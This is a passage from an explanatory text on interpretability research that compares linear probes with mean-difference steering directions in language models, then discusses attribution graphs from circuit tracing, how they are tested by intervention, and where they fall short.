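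Correlated activations also make it hard to compare two probes by their weights, for the same reason that collinear features have unstable coefficients. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for different kinds of truthfulness using a cosine weighted by the data's covariance, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes worked on other kinds of data, while the ordinary cosine between the probes' weights explained 56%.

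### Which direction detects better, and which steers better?

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the two directions in image classifiers. They added known features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how the activations changed. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, on three data sets, the mean difference aligned more closely with this change, while classifier weights separated the images better. The mean difference had an advantage in the first comparison because it estimates an average change in activations.

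In a more demanding test, the researchers tried to remove a shortcut from classifiers that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They retrained the classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity along the estimated timestamp direction. The share of VGG16's attribution that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% when they estimated the direction with the mean difference, but only to between 54% and 60% when they used the weights of four kinds of linear classifier. In ResNet-18, using the mean difference raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, so the penalty probably removed useful information as well.

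In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method learned each concept from 144 examples. To score steering, another language model gave each response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

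| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Same, chosen for best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Sparse autoencoders show the same gap between the two tasks. They split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. (*Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders.)

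The detection test was easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. That may be why the probe had no advantage there. Each method also had its own steering strength, so the comparison doesn't show which direction has more effect for the same amount of disruption.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, control for disruption. They measured how much each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences, and compared directions at strengths that changed these predictions equally. They also tested a whole range of directions, given by

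(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

This direction adjusts for covariance as fully as the probe does when λ is small, and it approaches the mean difference as λ grows. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and the properties were the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. On truthfulness, however, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer less than the mean difference did. The two directions were far apart, with a cosine of at most 0.46. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference mattered, the probe would have had a little over a third of the mean difference's effect. It actually had 21% of that effect in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

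On sentiment, the best probe initially steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But the probe was fitted on long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two of the three models. A direction with a strong covariance adjustment then had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

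An adjusted direction can steer a model better than the mean difference does. With matched texts, a strongly adjusted direction steered Gemma towards true answers 30% more effectively. More consistently, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property. These effects are changes in the probabilities of answers or words, and may not change the answer the model gives.

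A mean difference is also an association. If true statements in the data tend to be shorter than false ones, the mean difference will include a component for length. Pairs of examples that differ only in the property reduce this problem, because subtraction cancels whatever the two members share (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Some properties are easy to read from a model's activations but hard to steer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether Gemma takes a different amount of risk after a final gain or loss than after one that exists only on paper. A linear direction distinguished the two situations even in new prompts, but moving the activations along it didn't reliably change the model's choices. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tried to correct a language model's errors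 on medical questions by steering its activations in a fixed way. This did not help, and the probe's confidence about a case had no correlation with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002). About 88% of the difference between the groups the researchers compared overlapped with activity the model needed for the task, which may explain why the steering failed.

### Attribution graphs

Probes and steering usually concern one direction at a time, whereas *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) maps the effects of many features inside a model on one another. A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are active on only a few words and often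 have a recognisable meaning.

They then build a graph for one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns (which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word) and the factors that normalise the activations, keeping both at their values for that prompt. They also add fixed error terms so that the substitute reproduces the original activations exactly. The remaining connections between features are linear:

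input to feature t = Σ a_s·w_st + fixed terms

where a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s and w_st is the weight from s to t. Each product a_s·w_st is an edge of the attribution graph. The equation looks like a structural equation, but it describes a single prompt, and a feature becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold.

For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for saying D, A and G, which promote "DAG". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same kind of graph for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

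These graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the features with the most influence on the output. They add up influence along all paths with almost the same inverse-matrix formula as for total effects:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

But A contains the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that the edges into each feature add up to 1. An entry of B therefore measures a share of influence, not a total effect.

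The difference matters when paths have opposite signs. Suppose feature S adds 3 to an output and is also the only input to feature M, which subtracts 3 from the same output, and neither feature has any other connection. Removing S also switches off M, so the output doesn't change and the total effect of S is zero. After the scaling, S and M each have an edge of 0.5 into the output, and the edge from S to M is 1. The influence of S is therefore 0.5 + 1·0.5 = 1, the largest possible value. To get total effects in the frozen model, we would have to use the signed weights w_st in the formula, and the result would hold only while no feature crossed its threshold.

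### Why can raw weights between features mislead?

The weights between features are an imperfect guide to the model's general mechanism, even when they are the same for every prompt. The model has millions of features and only thousands of dimensions in which to represent them, so their directions overlap. Two unrelated features can then have a large weight between them, which has no effect if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Across a sample of 1,000 features, even some of the largest positive weights connected pairs that were never active together in about 150 million tokens (words or word fragments).

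One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. This made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. But the adjusted weight, like other measures of association, can misrepresent a causal effect. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the effect is strong. The adjustment also makes some very small weights large.

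### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, and the original may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path calculates the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, but the path for the size of the sum was mostly unaffected.

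They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts with a smaller model, removing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. Influence along all paths predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges alone. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 and reports comparable accuracy. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* found interesting structure with the method, but also hints that the substitute model may break a mechanism into different parts than the original does.

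The correlation of 0.72 is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only the sizes of effects, not their signs. The researchers also kept attention frozen during the interventions, which makes direct effects agree with the graph almost automatically. The informative part of the test is whether a change spreads correctly through several features. When the researchers changed activations in both models, the responses were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

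### What is easier than with observational data?

We needed the parents rule because we couldn't set X ourselves, but inside a neural network we can. Researchers can run the same prompt twice and change one activation in the second run. Any difference in the output is an effect of that change, provided they remove any randomness in word selection. They don't need to know the activation's parents, and no hidden common cause can bias the comparison.

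Steering experiments still need controls, because a large enough push in any direction changes the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its steering direction, which changes the language a model writes in, with random directions of the same length. Sadeghi and Becker also used a random direction as a control when they steered models towards treating a question as unanswerable. Their direction turned an extra 44% of the wrong answers that Llama gave inconsistently into "I don't know" or similar, compared with 7% for a random direction with the same side effect.

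Researchers can also choose a direction by its measured effect rather than by how well it predicts a label. Distributed Alignment Search does this by adjusting a direction until interventions along it change the output as intended. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses this method as the standard for judging probes of Llama-2-7B. The test takes a prompt about a person born in the 1920s and replaces the activation along one direction with its value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

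### What remains difficult?

An intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce. The birth-year test reduces this risk by using a value from a real prompt, although its combination with the other activations may still be unusual. The risk grows with the size of the change. Wu and colleagues found that responses followed the instructions less well as steering became stronger, whichever method they used. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the output, although features are never negative in normal use. Such interventions do change the model's output, but their effect may differ from the feature's effect on ordinary text.

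An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it can leave out the most important step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier word "Sally" caused this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. The model probably did so because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option marked B without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

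Several later projects address this gap. Anthropic's researchers have published an extension on the Transformer Circuits Thread that also breaks down attention. The group OpenMOSS has built graphs that include features for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead trains the model itself to use less than 0.5% of its attention connections while performing about as well. The circuits for particular tasks then need up to four times fewer attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

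The features may also be the wrong variables. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They often group related features by hand, which is subjective. Their substitute model also fails to reproduce some of the original model's activity. In one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were unexplained error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

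A different set of features gives a different graph, because an effect is direct only relative to the variables we include. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate substitute for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer. That graph is easier to read, but the original model may work in several steps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether researchers need to train substitute features at all. They found that the model's own MLP neurons give as sparse a description of its computations as sparse autoencoder features do, and they trace circuits through those neurons.
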